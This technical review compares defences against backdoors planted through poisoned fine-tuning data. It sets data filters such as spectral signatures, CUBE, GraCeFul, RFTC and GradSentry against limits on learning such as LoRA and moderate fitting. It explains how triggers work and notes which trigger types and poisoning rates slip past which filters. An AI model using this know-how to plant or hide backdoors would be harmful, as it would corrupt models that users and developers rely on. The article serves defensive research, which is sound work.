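# Backdoor defences for fine-tuning: filtering poisoned data or limiting what a model can learn

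## How poisoned fine-tuning data plants a backdoor

After its first, general round of training, a large language model can continue almost any text. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round that fits the model to a job, such as answering customers, sorting reviews or following instructions. The fine-tuning data consists of inputs, each paired with the answer the model should give. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until those answers become likely.

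A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a sentence or a style. Anyone who can add or edit training examples can try to plant one, and the examples they write or alter for this purpose are called poisoned. Attackers often get this opportunity because people who fine-tune models seldom write all their own data. *P2P* (2025) describes a victim who lacks data for the task and so uses open third-party datasets or pays outsiders to annotate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also point to crowdsourced and community-built instruction sets, which are hard to vet. Some defenders look for and remove the poisoned examples, while others leave them in and limit how training can change the weights.

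### One poisoned example in training

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) includes a harmless example of a backdoor. A small open model learns to answer "What is the capital of Peru?" with "The answer is Lima." Many of the questions include a guess from the user, such as Quito, and the model learns to give the right answer whatever the guess. In a fraction of these question-answer pairs, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to agree with the guess.

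The training procedure treats both sorts alike. For each pair it computes a loss, which is large when the model finds the given answer improbable:

ℓ(x, y) = −Σₖ log p(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Here x is the input and yₖ is the k-th token (word or piece of a word) of the answer. Suppose the model at first gives "Quito", the only token that matters here, a probability of 1%. The loss on that token is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6; at a probability of 90% it would be about 0.1. The gradient gives the direction and steepness of the loss's rise for each weight, and training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. The upward push on the score that the model's last layer gives the target token is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it falls from 0.99 at the start to 0.1 once the probability reaches 90%. An example that contradicts what the model already does therefore produces a strong push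 at first.

Many different weight changes would make "Quito" more likely. The model could learn to name Quito as Peru's capital everywhere, to agree with every user's guess, or to agree only when "Quartz ledger:" comes first. The first two changes worsen the answers to clean examples, which raises the loss on those examples and produces gradients that counteract the changes. The third lowers the loss on the poisoned examples without raising it on the clean ones.

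*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) writes the fine-tuning loss as the sum of one term for the normal task and one for the backdoor task, and training reduces both at once. According to *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a shortcut from trigger to answer is the easiest way to reduce the second term, because the trigger almost never occurs in natural text. The experiment in that paper uses 400 clean harmful requests with refusals as answers and 400 poisoned ones with compliant answers. The inputs differ only by the trigger, so no other feature predicts which answer is correct.

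Clean examples in a poisoned dataset protect ordinary behaviour, but they also help to single out the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to produce a backdoor on its own but produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples that had the same task and format. They saw this in language models and in an image classifier, and used a toy model to show how clean examples can resolve the ambiguity about which feature goes with the bad behaviour. The harm in a poisoned example therefore depends partly on the other examples in the dataset, and a reviewer who judges examples one at a time can underestimate what the whole set will teach.

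Ordinary testing does little to reveal a backdoor, because the validation score barely changes. In the "Quartz ledger" case, the backdoored models still answer about 88% of untriggered questions correctly, the same as before. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with older data poisoning, which aims to make a model worse at everything and which a held-out validation set exposes fairly easily. To find a backdoor, a tester would have to guess the trigger, and a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400 million two-word phrases alone.

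### Who controls what

From here on, the attacker can only add or alter some of the training examples, and cannot change the starting weights, the loss function or the length of training. The defender has the complete dataset and runs the training, but does not know which examples are poisoned or what the trigger is. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes the same assumptions for models that answer questions about images, and its defender needs no extra data known to be clean. Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access (training data, model weights, published adapters and a provider's fine-tuning interface), and the literature most often assumes access to training data.

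Defences differ in what they assume the defender knows. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim, such as making the model comply with harmful requests, but not the trigger. Knowing the aim is an advantage, so results that depend on it may not hold for a defender who lacks it.

A downloaded model that already contains a backdoor is a separate problem. Iwahana and colleagues distinguish a model trainer, who has the data and controls the training, from a model recipient, who gets finished weights from someone else. In the second case, the attacker controlled both the data and the training algorithm. The recipient has no examples to filter and no training run to restrict, and can only probe the model for a backdoor, or train or edit it further to try to remove one. A recipient may have even less access. *An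 Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) considers a user who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs.

Someone who fine-tunes an untrusted model on untrusted data may face both problems. The defences compared here address only the risk from the data. Neither filtering the new examples nor limiting how much fine-tuning changes the weights removes a backdoor that was already there.

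### What a trigger can look like

Four kinds of trigger recur in experiments on text:

- Rare word: the attacker inserts a token that hardly ever occurs in normal text, such as "cf" or "mn", two examples that *GradSentry* (2026) mentions.
- Fixed sentence: the same sentence turns up in every poisoned input, such as "I watched this 3D movie" in a set of film reviews.
- Syntax: a paraphrase gives the input an unusual sentence structure, for instance an opening subordinate clause, and keeps the meaning.
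- Writing style: a rewrite puts the input into the manner of the Bible or of Shakespeare, again with the meaning intact.

As Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) observe in *Mind the Style of Text!*, all four triggers are features that have no bearing on the task. The style of a review, for example, does not determine whether it is favourable. A defender could search for a rare word or a stock sentence, but a syntactic or stylistic trigger spreads over the whole input, and the poisoned examples may have no particular word in common. *Hidden Killer* reports attack success above 90% for syntactic triggers, even under a defence that cut the success of inserted words and sentences to about 50%.

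In *Mind the Style of Text!*, attacks using style triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time in almost all cases, but the attackers had also added a second loss term that trained the model to tell poisoned examples from clean ones. An attacker who can change only the data cannot add this term. Style triggers can still work without it, since Iwahana and colleagues trained Shakespeare-style backdoors into models with poisoned examples and the standard loss.

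Li and colleagues describe other triggers, such as a topic or the language a user writes in, and conclude that a trigger is better understood as a conditional pattern than as a single string.

### Five measures on one small dataset

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 question-answer pairs, 20 of which an attacker has poisoned as in the "Quartz ledger" example. The company trains one model on all 1,000 pairs and tests it on 200 ordinary questions and 100 triggered questions that contain a wrong guess. Separately, it runs a filter over the 1,000 pairs. The filter flags 30, of which 18 are poisoned.

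| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | poisoned examples as a share of all training examples | 20 of 1,000 = 2% |
| Clean accuracy | correct answers as a share of ordinary test inputs | 176 of 200 = 88% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants | 95 of 100 = 95% |
| Recall | poisoned examples that the filter catches, as a share of all poisoned examples | 18 of 20 = 90% |
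| Precision | poisoned examples as a share of all flagged examples | 18 of 30 = 60% |

If the company deletes everything the filter flagged, it loses 12 good examples and keeps two poisoned ones among the 970 that remain. Precision and recall measure these two errors respectively. A recall of 90% doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate (ASR) after retraining, which is the measure that matters, because a few poisoned examples may be enough to plant the backdoor.

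The same number of poisoned examples can give very different poisoning rates, depending on the size of the dataset. Iwahana and colleagues used 200 poisoned examples with 20,000 clean ones, a rate of about 1%; with 2,000 clean examples, the rate would be about 9%. Papers also calculate the rate from different totals. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) poisons 10% of the examples outside the attacker's target class, which is 5% of the whole dataset if it is split evenly between two classes. The *Hidden Killer* experiments poisoned 20% or 30% of all training examples, rates chosen to maximise the ASR while keeping the drop in clean accuracy below 2%.

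ASR can also mislead. If the attacker wants every triggered review to come out as "positive", a positive result for a review that really is positive isn't evidence of a backdoor, so Qi and colleagues compute the *Hidden Killer* figures only on test items with a different true label. For backdoors that unlock harmful answers, Iwahana and colleagues check the responses to 99 test prompts for refusal keywords and count every response without a recognisable refusal as a success. A garbled reply can therefore count as a success, and each prompt moves the figure by about one percentage point. ASR should also be compared with how often a model with no backdoor gives the attacker's desired output on the same inputs. In the invented case, an unpoisoned model might endorse the wrong guess 6 times in 100 by mistake, so a defence that reduced the ASR from 95% to 6% would have removed all of the backdoor's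 measurable effect.

### LoRA and adapters

One restriction on weight changes is already in wide use, for reasons of memory and storage that have nothing to do with security. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the original weights and train only a small correction to them. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, and for a matrix W₀ the method uses

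W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ stays fixed and training changes only B and A. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so that the model begins fine-tuning exactly as it was.

Full fine-tuning can change all 16,777,216 numbers in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. At rank 4, B and A together hold 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 32,768 numbers, or one for every 512 in the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8 as its example, which doubles the count to 65,536. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix and cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

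Rank limits the form of the change as well as the number of trainable parameters. A reduces the layer's input vector x from 4,096 numbers to four, and B expands those four into a full-length correction, so the correction can depend on x only through those four numbers. That leaves little room for a whole new skill, but perhaps plenty for a rule as simple as "if the phrase is there, agree". Iwahana and colleagues planted their backdoors through LoRA in their main experiments.

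The trained B and A matrices for a whole model form an adapter, a term that also covers the small sets of added weights from similar methods. An adapter is separate from the original model, so its owner can add BA into the weights, subtract it again and put another adapter in its place. People publish and exchange adapters freely, so an attacker can train a backdoored adapter and upload it. Li and colleagues list this route separately from data poisoning. Whoever downloads the adapter is in the recipient's position, with a finished adapter and no training data to inspect.

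### Two places to intervene

A defender who has the data and runs the training can filter the data or limit what the model learns from it. A filtering defence scores the examples and removes those that appear poisoned before training. *GradSentry*, for instance, uses the gradient each example produces. An update-limiting defence trains on all the data but restricts the size, rank, duration or direction of the weight changes, in the hope that the model can still learn the legitimate task but not the backdoor.

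Filtering data and limiting updates differ in three ways. The first is whether the defence comes with a guarantee. The strongest guarantee is a certificate, which is a proof that a prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples are poisoned. The second is how well the defence works against kinds of trigger that its designers never tested. The third is its drawbacks, which include the good examples a filter deletes and whatever a limit on updates stops the model from learning.

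## The case for finding and removing poisoned examples

The main argument for filtering is that a model can't learn a backdoor from examples it never trains on, so the defender doesn't need to restrict how it learns from the rest. If the company in the example above could delete all 20 poisoned pairs before training, nothing in the remaining data would connect "Quartz ledger:" with a wrong answer. The company could then fine-tune at any rank and for as long as it wanted, and the model would keep its full capacity to learn the legitimate task.

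Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, consider filtering the most effective defence against a poisoned dataset. They compared their filter with MuScleLoRA, a defence that restricts the weight updates. On a set of trivia questions, both stopped the backdoor, but MuScleLoRA lowered clean accuracy from 63% to 40%, while the filter left it unchanged. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, point out that deleting poisoned examples also removes the attacker's chosen answers, which stay in the data if a defender only rewrites the inputs.

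A filter also gives the defender a list of suspect examples, which a limit on weight updates does not. Someone can read 30 flagged examples in a few minutes, see what the attacker was trying to do, and look up where the examples came from. If most of them came from one annotator or one downloaded file, the company can throw out the rest of that source, including any poisoned examples the filter missed.

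Filtering depends on poisoned examples differing from clean ones in a way the defender can measure without knowing the trigger. Researchers have tried several measurements since 2018, and each shows something about when this condition holds.

### Outliers in a classifier's representations

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found a measurable difference in image classifiers. A trained network converts each image into a list of numbers, its representation, and the last layers choose a label from those numbers. The defender trains a network on all the data, poison included, and collects the representations R(xᵢ) of every training image with a given label. The next step is to subtract their average R̄ and find the direction v along which they vary most, which is the top singular vector of the centred data. Each image then gets an outlier score:

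τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The defender sets an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, removes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring images from each label, and retrains the network from scratch.

Poisoned images score highly because the trigger is a strong clue to the label. A network that has learned to use it shifts the representations of all triggered images in the same direction, which adds variance along it. When Tran and colleagues mixed backdoored images of planes, labelled as birds, into the real bird images, the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the next rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The method failed on raw pixels, where ordinary differences between images obscured the trigger.

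Their paper also includes a condition under which the two groups must separate. Let ε now be the share of poisoned examples, μ_D and μ_W the average representations of the clean and the poisoned group, and σ² an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. If

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some cut-off along v exists that fewer than a share ε of the clean examples exceed and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones fall short of. At 5% poison the averages have to lie about 11σ apart, and at 1% about 24σ. The constant 6 is loose, as Tran and colleagues say, and groups that miss the condition may still separate. But the formula does show why rare poison is harder to find this way: a handful of examples adds little variance, so each one has to stand out more.

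The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 5,000 for each of ten labels. With 250 poisoned images, the network misclassified about 90% of triggered test images. After filtering and retraining, that rate was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The defender has to guess the bound on the amount of poison, though, and doesn't know which label to suspect. With a bound of 250, the algorithm as written removes 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in all, to catch at most 250. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts this filtering method to models of program code, where attacks succeeded every time at a poisoning rate of 1%.

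*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the related observation that a backdoored network gives a real negative film review and a poisoned one the same label for different reasons. It responds to signs of negativity in the real review, and to signs of the original class together with the trigger in the poisoned one. The defender takes the activations of the last hidden layer for all examples with one label, compresses them to fewer dimensions, and splits them into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.

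K-means returns two clusters whether or not the data contains poison, as the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes, so the defender needs another test to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. A common choice is the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many clean sets of images scored as high as sets that contained triggered images, or higher. Those triggers came from weaknesses in normally trained models, so deliberately planted ones may be easier to separate. However, the 2021 survey reports poor separation for a planted single-pixel trigger, although Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel backdoors with their outlier score.

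### From images to text: CUBE

*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) adapted clustering to text classifiers in a filter called CUBE. The defender again trains on the whole dataset first, then compresses each example's last hidden state to ten numbers and runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without needing their number set in advance. For each label, the defender keeps the largest cluster and drops everything else.

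The table shows the ASR on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, at a 10% poisoning rate. The last column is for a perfect filter, which removes every poisoned example and no clean ones.

| Trigger | No defence | CUBE | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 16% | 12% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 24% | 15% |
| Syntax | 86% | 46% | 32% |
| Writing style | 77% | 22% | 29% |

Even a perfect filter leaves an ASR above zero, because a model with no backdoor also misclassifies some of these altered sentences. CUBE's ASR is close to the perfect filter's in three rows. In the last row it appears to be lower, so differences of several points may be chance. The gap for syntax is wider, at 13 points. Cui and colleagues adapted or tested four older defences that search only for suspicious words, and these left the ASR for syntax and style above 80%.

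### Filters for free-form answers

CUBE groups examples by label, but questions with free-form answers have no labels. CUBE also requires the defender to fine-tune the model on the poisoned data to find the poisoned examples, and then to fine-tune again. Wu and colleagues designed GraCeFul to avoid both problems.

GraCeFul works on gradients instead of hidden states. Before any fine-tuning, the defender computes the gradient that each example would produce in the model's output layer, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A cosine transform then splits each gradient into low- and high-frequency components. The defender keeps the lowest-frequency 1/64 of these, compresses them to 32 numbers per example, sorts the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. Wu and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor's gradients should look different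 because a backdoor maps many inputs to one output and is simpler to learn than the real task.

Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on four question-answering datasets with three kinds of attack, all at 10% poison, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0% in all twelve cases. Filtering one dataset took 40 minutes, compared with 114 minutes for CUBE. On WebQA, a set of web-search questions, the filter caught only 87% to 89% of the poison, leaving about 40 of the 340 poisoned examples in the data, yet the ASR was still 0%. Evidently, a filter can miss some poisoned examples and still stop the backdoor. However, the researchers counted only exact matches with the attacker's text as successful attacks, and they describe their ASR figures as lower bounds.

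GraCeFul did much worse when another group, Chen and colleagues, tested it on Chinese–English translation at poisoning rates between 1% and 5%. On one dataset it caught 49% of the examples with rare-word triggers and 34% of those with triggers made of two interjections, and the ASR stayed at 79% and 87% respectively. It caught 98% of the examples with syntactic triggers, and the ASR fell to zero. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to noise and to an assumption that the dataset contains a single trigger. The word and interjection attacks each used three variants of the trigger, while the syntactic attack used one. Their figures suggest that the filter may have caught some variants and missed others entirely, and a missed variant can still plant its backdoor. For the interjection triggers, GraCeFul's recall was 34% on this dataset and 67% on a question-answering set, which is about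 what it would be if the filter had caught every example of one variant and two variants respectively.

Chen and colleagues' filter, RFTC, checks only the answers. A small model trained for the same task produces its own answer to each input. The defender splits the answer in the dataset into sentences and counts how many two-word sequences each sentence shares with the small model's answer. If any sentence shares too few, the defender marks the example as suspect. A sentence such as "Get out of my way!" at the end of a translation would fail this check, but about 11% to 15% of the clean examples in the translation tests also fail because their wording differs from the small model's.

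RFTC then clusters the suspect answers by their TF-IDF values, which give a word more weight the more often it occurs in an answer and the fewer other answers contain it. Poisoned answers that share a malicious sentence end up close together, while clean ones are more spread out. K-means divides the suspects into up to ten clusters, and the defender returns the most spread-out cluster to the training set and deletes the rest. On the two full translation datasets, RFTC caught 96% to 99.8% of the poison without removing a measurable share of clean examples, and the ASR fell to 0%.

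RFTC requires that the small model not contain the same backdoor and that answers be predictable enough for a comparison of their wording to make sense. Translations and short answers are predictable enough, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers are harder, since two good replies to a request for advice may share hardly any phrases.

### GradSentry step by step

*GradSentry* (May 2026) keeps GraCeFul's per-example gradients but drops the comparison between examples. Each one gets a score from the shape of its own gradient:

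1. Compute the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the output layer. For Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, this is a matrix of 32,000 by 4,096 numbers. To save time, keep only the first eighth of the rows and of the columns.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values of what remains, σ₁ to σ₁₆. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and each singular value is the strength of one of them.
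3. Divide each singular value by the sum of all 16 to get shares pⱼ, and compute the normalised entropy: H̄ = −(Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ) / ln 16. The result is near 0 if a single pattern dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong.
4. Draw a smooth curve through the distribution of scores for the whole dataset. If it has one peak towards 0 and another towards 1, place the threshold at the lowest point between them. If it doesn't, use 0.7.
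5. Remove every example that scores above the threshold, and fine-tune on the rest.

A case with four singular values instead of 16 shows how the score behaves. Suppose one example has singular values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.708, and dividing by ln 4 gives a score of 0.51. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter keeps this example. A second example has singular values of 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 2, so its shares are 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. Its score is 0.99, so the filter removes it. The score depends only on how evenly the strength is spread, so doubling every singular value would leave both scores unchanged.

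The proposed explanation is that a clean example mostly strengthens patterns the model already has, so its gradient is concentrated in a few directions. A poisoned example has to keep the normal answer and also attach something new to the trigger, which spreads its gradient over more directions.

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA at rank 4 on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The four attacks used rare words, a fixed sentence, several trigger words spread over different parts of the input, and a Bible-like style. Without a defence, the ASR ranged from 50% to 99.5%. With GradSentry, the ASR was 0% and recall was 100% in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. The results were the same for full fine-tuning, as one would expect of a filter applied before training.

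The table compares the three filters across those 16 settings. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Filter | Recall | F1 | Filtering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98–100% | 31–71% | 249–964 s |
| GraCeFul | 89–100% | 94–100% | 194–584 s |
| GradSentry | 100% | 70–99.9% | 99–209 s |

The three defences are practically tied on ASR, the measure that matters most. CUBE also brought it to 0% in all 16 settings, and GraCeFul did so in 15, with 0.3% in the other. GradSentry's perfect recall therefore gave it almost no advantage at this poisoning rate. Its F1 was above 97% on three of the datasets but around 70% on WebQA, because clean and poisoned scores overlapped and nearly half of the examples it removed were clean. A better argument for GradSentry is how well it works when the poisoning rate changes.

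### Very rare poison and poisoned majorities

A clustering filter has to divide the data into groups and then decide which group is the poison. The first step is hard when poison is very rare. With a few dozen poisoned examples among thousands, the filter may split the data by an ordinary difference between clean examples, such as subject or length, and then discard clean data. Chen and colleagues saw this when they ran RFTC's clustering step without the comparison of answers that comes before it. At 5% and 2% poison, it flagged no clean examples, but at 1% it flagged between 23% and 44% of them, depending on the trigger.

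The comparison helps because it removes most of the clean examples before clustering, so poison makes up a larger share of what remains. With both steps, RFTC flagged no clean examples even at 1%. However, its recall for rare-word triggers at that rate was only 65%, again close to two variants out of three.

When poison is in the majority, a filter that keeps the largest cluster fails even if the clusters are perfectly distinct. GraCeFul discards the smaller cluster, so it would delete the clean examples and train on the poison. Wu and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that attackers poison only a small share of the data to stay hidden. That seems right for a dataset as a whole, but CUBE keeps the largest cluster within each label. Suppose a dataset has ten labels of equal size, and an attacker poisons 10% of the examples, all drawn from nine of the labels, and relabels them with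 the tenth. Poison then makes up half of the examples with that label, so CUBE may keep the poison and discard the clean examples.

GradSentry has no such rule, because it treats a high score as suspicious no matter how many other examples share it. The developers tested poisoning rates from 1% to 90% and averaged the results over all datasets and attacks. GradSentry's recall was 100% at every rate. Above 50% poison, its F1 averaged 98.8%, while CUBE and GraCeFul dropped to 50% or less. At 5% and below, its F1 averaged 82%, still well ahead of the other two. With perfect recall, an F1 of 82% means a precision of roughly 70%, so about three in ten of the removed examples were clean.

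Scoring each example separately also helps with small datasets. On the smallest samples the developers tried, CUBE and GraCeFul could not run, while GradSentry still gave usable results. Clustering can give inconsistent results even with enough data. On Google search questions with a fixed-sentence trigger and 10% poison, CUBE's F1 was 25% in tests by Wu and colleagues and 71% in the GradSentry experiments, which used almost the same set-up.

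A score computed from a single example cannot, however, reflect the help that clean examples gave the backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

### When the scores do not form two groups

GradSentry scores each example independently of the others, but it sets its threshold at the valley between two peaks in the whole dataset's distribution of scores. A dataset with no poison has no second peak, or only an accidental one, and a very small dataset may not have one either. In those cases the filter falls back on a threshold of 0.7.

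No single threshold suits every model. For Llama-2-7B, the best threshold in hindsight was between 0.75 and 0.76 on three of the datasets and about 0.82 on WebQA. A fallback of 0.7 catches the poison there but also removes some clean data. Poisoned examples also tended to score higher in tests with six other models on the trivia questions, but the best thresholds ranged from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral to about 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia-6.9B. The fallback leaves no margin for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, and it could be too high for another model.

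The developers also ran the filters on data with no poison in it, which may well be what a company has. GradSentry kept 97% of the examples on average, against 79% for GraCeFul and 73% for CUBE. GraCeFul always makes two clusters and deletes one, so it threw away almost half the examples in the clean WebQA data. In its own tests, RFTC removed between 0.04% and 9% of the examples in each clean dataset.

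### What the scores pick up

How clearly poison stands out depends heavily on which layer the defender examines. When Wu and colleagues ran GraCeFul on gradients from the first layer instead of the output layer, the ASR stayed between 60% and 99%. GradSentry's F1 was 99.8% with the output layer but only 18.2% with the best of the middle layers. At 10% poison, a filter that flags the entire dataset also has an F1 of 18.2%. The developers say this is because a backdoor is meant to change the output, so the layer closest to the output shows it most clearly.

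The attacks in these experiments also change the output in an unusually visible way. Although the trigger varies between attacks, the poisoned answer in all 16 settings is the correct answer followed by the same invitation to click on a malicious link.

This matters because of how the gradient is built. For the output layer, it has the form

∇L = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

with one term for each token t of the answer. Here pₜ holds the model's predicted probabilities, eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and hₜ is the hidden state. Each term is a single pattern in the sense of step 2, so an answer of T tokens can have at most T singular values above zero. It follows that its normalised entropy cannot exceed ln T / ln 16 when T is below 16. A clean answer of three tokens can score 0.40 at most, far below any of the thresholds. The invitation to click adds at least seven tokens, and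 the ceiling for ten is 0.83.

The high scores of poisoned examples may therefore come partly from their length. The developers' explanation could still be right, but every attack used the same addition, so the experiments can't distinguish the two. In the "Quartz ledger" case, the poisoned answer names Quito where the clean one names Lima, and both are about equally long. Spectral entropy might still separate them, since the model assigns "Quito" a much lower probability, but the published tests don't show whether it does. A filter that works well on trivia could also remove many more clean examples from a set of instructions and essays, because a paragraph of good advice has far more than 16 tokens and the ceiling on short answers' scores doesn't apply to it.

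RFTC depends more explicitly on the output, because it can only group poisoned answers that share some wording. The classifier methods depend on a shared target label. In each case, the evidence supports only the premise that poisoned examples are easy to separate when the attacker wants the same thing from all of them, which is narrower than the premise filtering needs. An attacker who knows the defence may also try to make the poisoned examples look ordinary. GradSentry kept its 100% recall against one such attack, and its developers claim robustness only to attacks of that type.

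## The case for limiting how much a model can learn

A filter can fail when poisoned examples look like clean ones. Limiting what the model learns avoids this problem because nobody has to identify the poisoned examples. In the "Quartz ledger" dataset, 980 examples teach the model to answer correctly and 20 teach it to agree with a wrong guess when the phrase appears. If the model can learn only what most examples have in common, it will learn to answer the questions but not the exception.

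Limiting how much a model can learn relies on the assumption that the model learns the legitimate task before the backdoor, with enough of a gap for the defender to stop training in between. The defender doesn't need a threshold, an estimate of the poisoning rate or a theory about what the attacker wants, and the poisoned examples don't need to share an answer or stand out in any other way. The simplest limits are settings that every training program already has, such as the number of passes over the data.

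### Two stages of fine-tuning

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) proposed the idea in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*. They built on earlier research, which found that a pretrained language model trained on mislabelled data first learns general patterns, then stops improving for a while, and only then memorises the wrong labels. Poisoned examples are also a minority with unusual labels, so the model might learn them late too.

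To check this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on film-review sentences from SST-2, using rare words as triggers, and tested it repeatedly during training. Clean accuracy rose first and the ASR followed. The model's internal representations changed in the same order. Early in training, the representations of negative reviews with a trigger lay among those of ordinary negative reviews. By the end, they had moved into four separate clusters, one for each trigger word. Zhu and colleagues call the early stage moderate fitting and the later stage overfitting, and they tried three ways of keeping the model in the early stage.

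A defender can limit how much a model learns in two simple ways. One is to cut the number of epochs, which are full passes over the data, from ten to one or two. The other is to keep the ten epochs and lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by a factor of up to 40.

The third way is to reduce the model's capacity, meaning how much the trainable weights can express. LoRA already does this to some extent, but it restricts each matrix separately. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers, so LoRA on two matrices per layer makes 24 independent corrections, and their ranks add up. Zhu and colleagues wanted a single limit for the whole model. They joined all the trainable weights of the adapter into one long vector V and generated it from a few numbers:

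V = Proj₂(σ(Proj₁(E)))

Here E is a trainable vector, Proj₁ compresses it to a small number of values (the bottleneck), σ is a simple non-linear function, and Proj₂ expands the result to the full length of V. Training adjusts E and both projections while the original model stays frozen. The bottleneck ranged from one to 256 values.

Even with a bottleneck of one, the formula allows any V, because Proj₂ is trainable and has a separate number for every weight in V. The adapter can therefore still hold any backdoor it could hold without the bottleneck. The bottleneck more likely works by slowing training. Each weight in V is a sum of as many products as the bottleneck has values, so if a training step changes every product slightly, a sum of one product moves less than a sum of 256. One of the experiments supports this reading, because the representations after full training with a bottleneck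 of one looked much like those of the 256-value version early in its training. If this reading is right, all three methods limit how far training gets without making the backdoor impossible to learn.

### Good results on rare words, weaker ones elsewhere

The method worked very well against rare-word triggers. On SST-2, with a type of adapter that inserts small extra layers, reducing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 lowered the ASR from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. An ASR of 8% is about what one would expect from a model with no backdoor, since even Cui and colleagues' perfect filter left an ASR of 12% for this kind of trigger.

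Fixed sentences and writing styles were harder to stop. The table shows the ASR on SST-2 under the loosest and the tightest version of each limit.

| Limit | Fixed sentence | Writing style |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of 32, then 1 (LoRA) | 100% → 42% | 86% → 61% |
| 15 epochs, then 1 | 100% → 35% | 87% → 62% |
| Learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, then 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% → 61% | 86% → 42% |

Clean accuracy fell by between half a point and four points. It fell most with training limited to a single epoch, which brought the fixed-sentence ASR down to 35%. With syntactic triggers and 10% of the data poisoned, the ASR was still 42% at a bottleneck of one.

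The 42% for syntax is a modest failure, since the baseline with a perfect filter was 32%. For fixed sentences the baseline was only 15%, so a good part of the backdoor survived at 42%. The baselines come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. The older defences that Zhu and colleagues tested did far worse on syntax, at 86% to 93%.

A more practical difficulty is choosing the limit, because the best setting depends on the trigger. Against style triggers, the lowest learning rate worked best, and the bottleneck left the ASR at around 60% however tight it was. Against fixed-sentence triggers, training for one epoch or using the tightest bottleneck worked much better than the lowest learning rate. Researchers can tell which setting works because they have test inputs containing the trigger, but a defender without the trigger can measure only clean accuracy. That can be high even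 when the backdoor works. With LoRA and a bottleneck of 4, for instance, clean accuracy on the fixed-sentence data was 94% while the ASR was 98%.

The defence also weakens as the poison becomes less rare. The next table gives the ASR on SST-2 with a LoRA bottleneck of one.

| Poisoning rate | Rare word | Syntax |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10.2% | – |
| 5% | 11.0% | – |
| 10% | 11.6% | 42.1% |
| 12.5% | 14.5% | 48.4% |
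| 15% | – | 53.8% |
| 20% | – | 65.9% |

If the model learns common patterns first, it should learn a backdoor earlier when more of the training examples contain it, and the rise in the syntax column fits that. At a 20% poisoning rate, the ASR is about twice the baseline. Zhu and colleagues suggest that syntactic triggers are easier to learn because they change the whole sentence, whereas a rare word changes only one spot. They also use this to explain why training for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate did little against syntactic triggers on a set of news articles sorted by topic.

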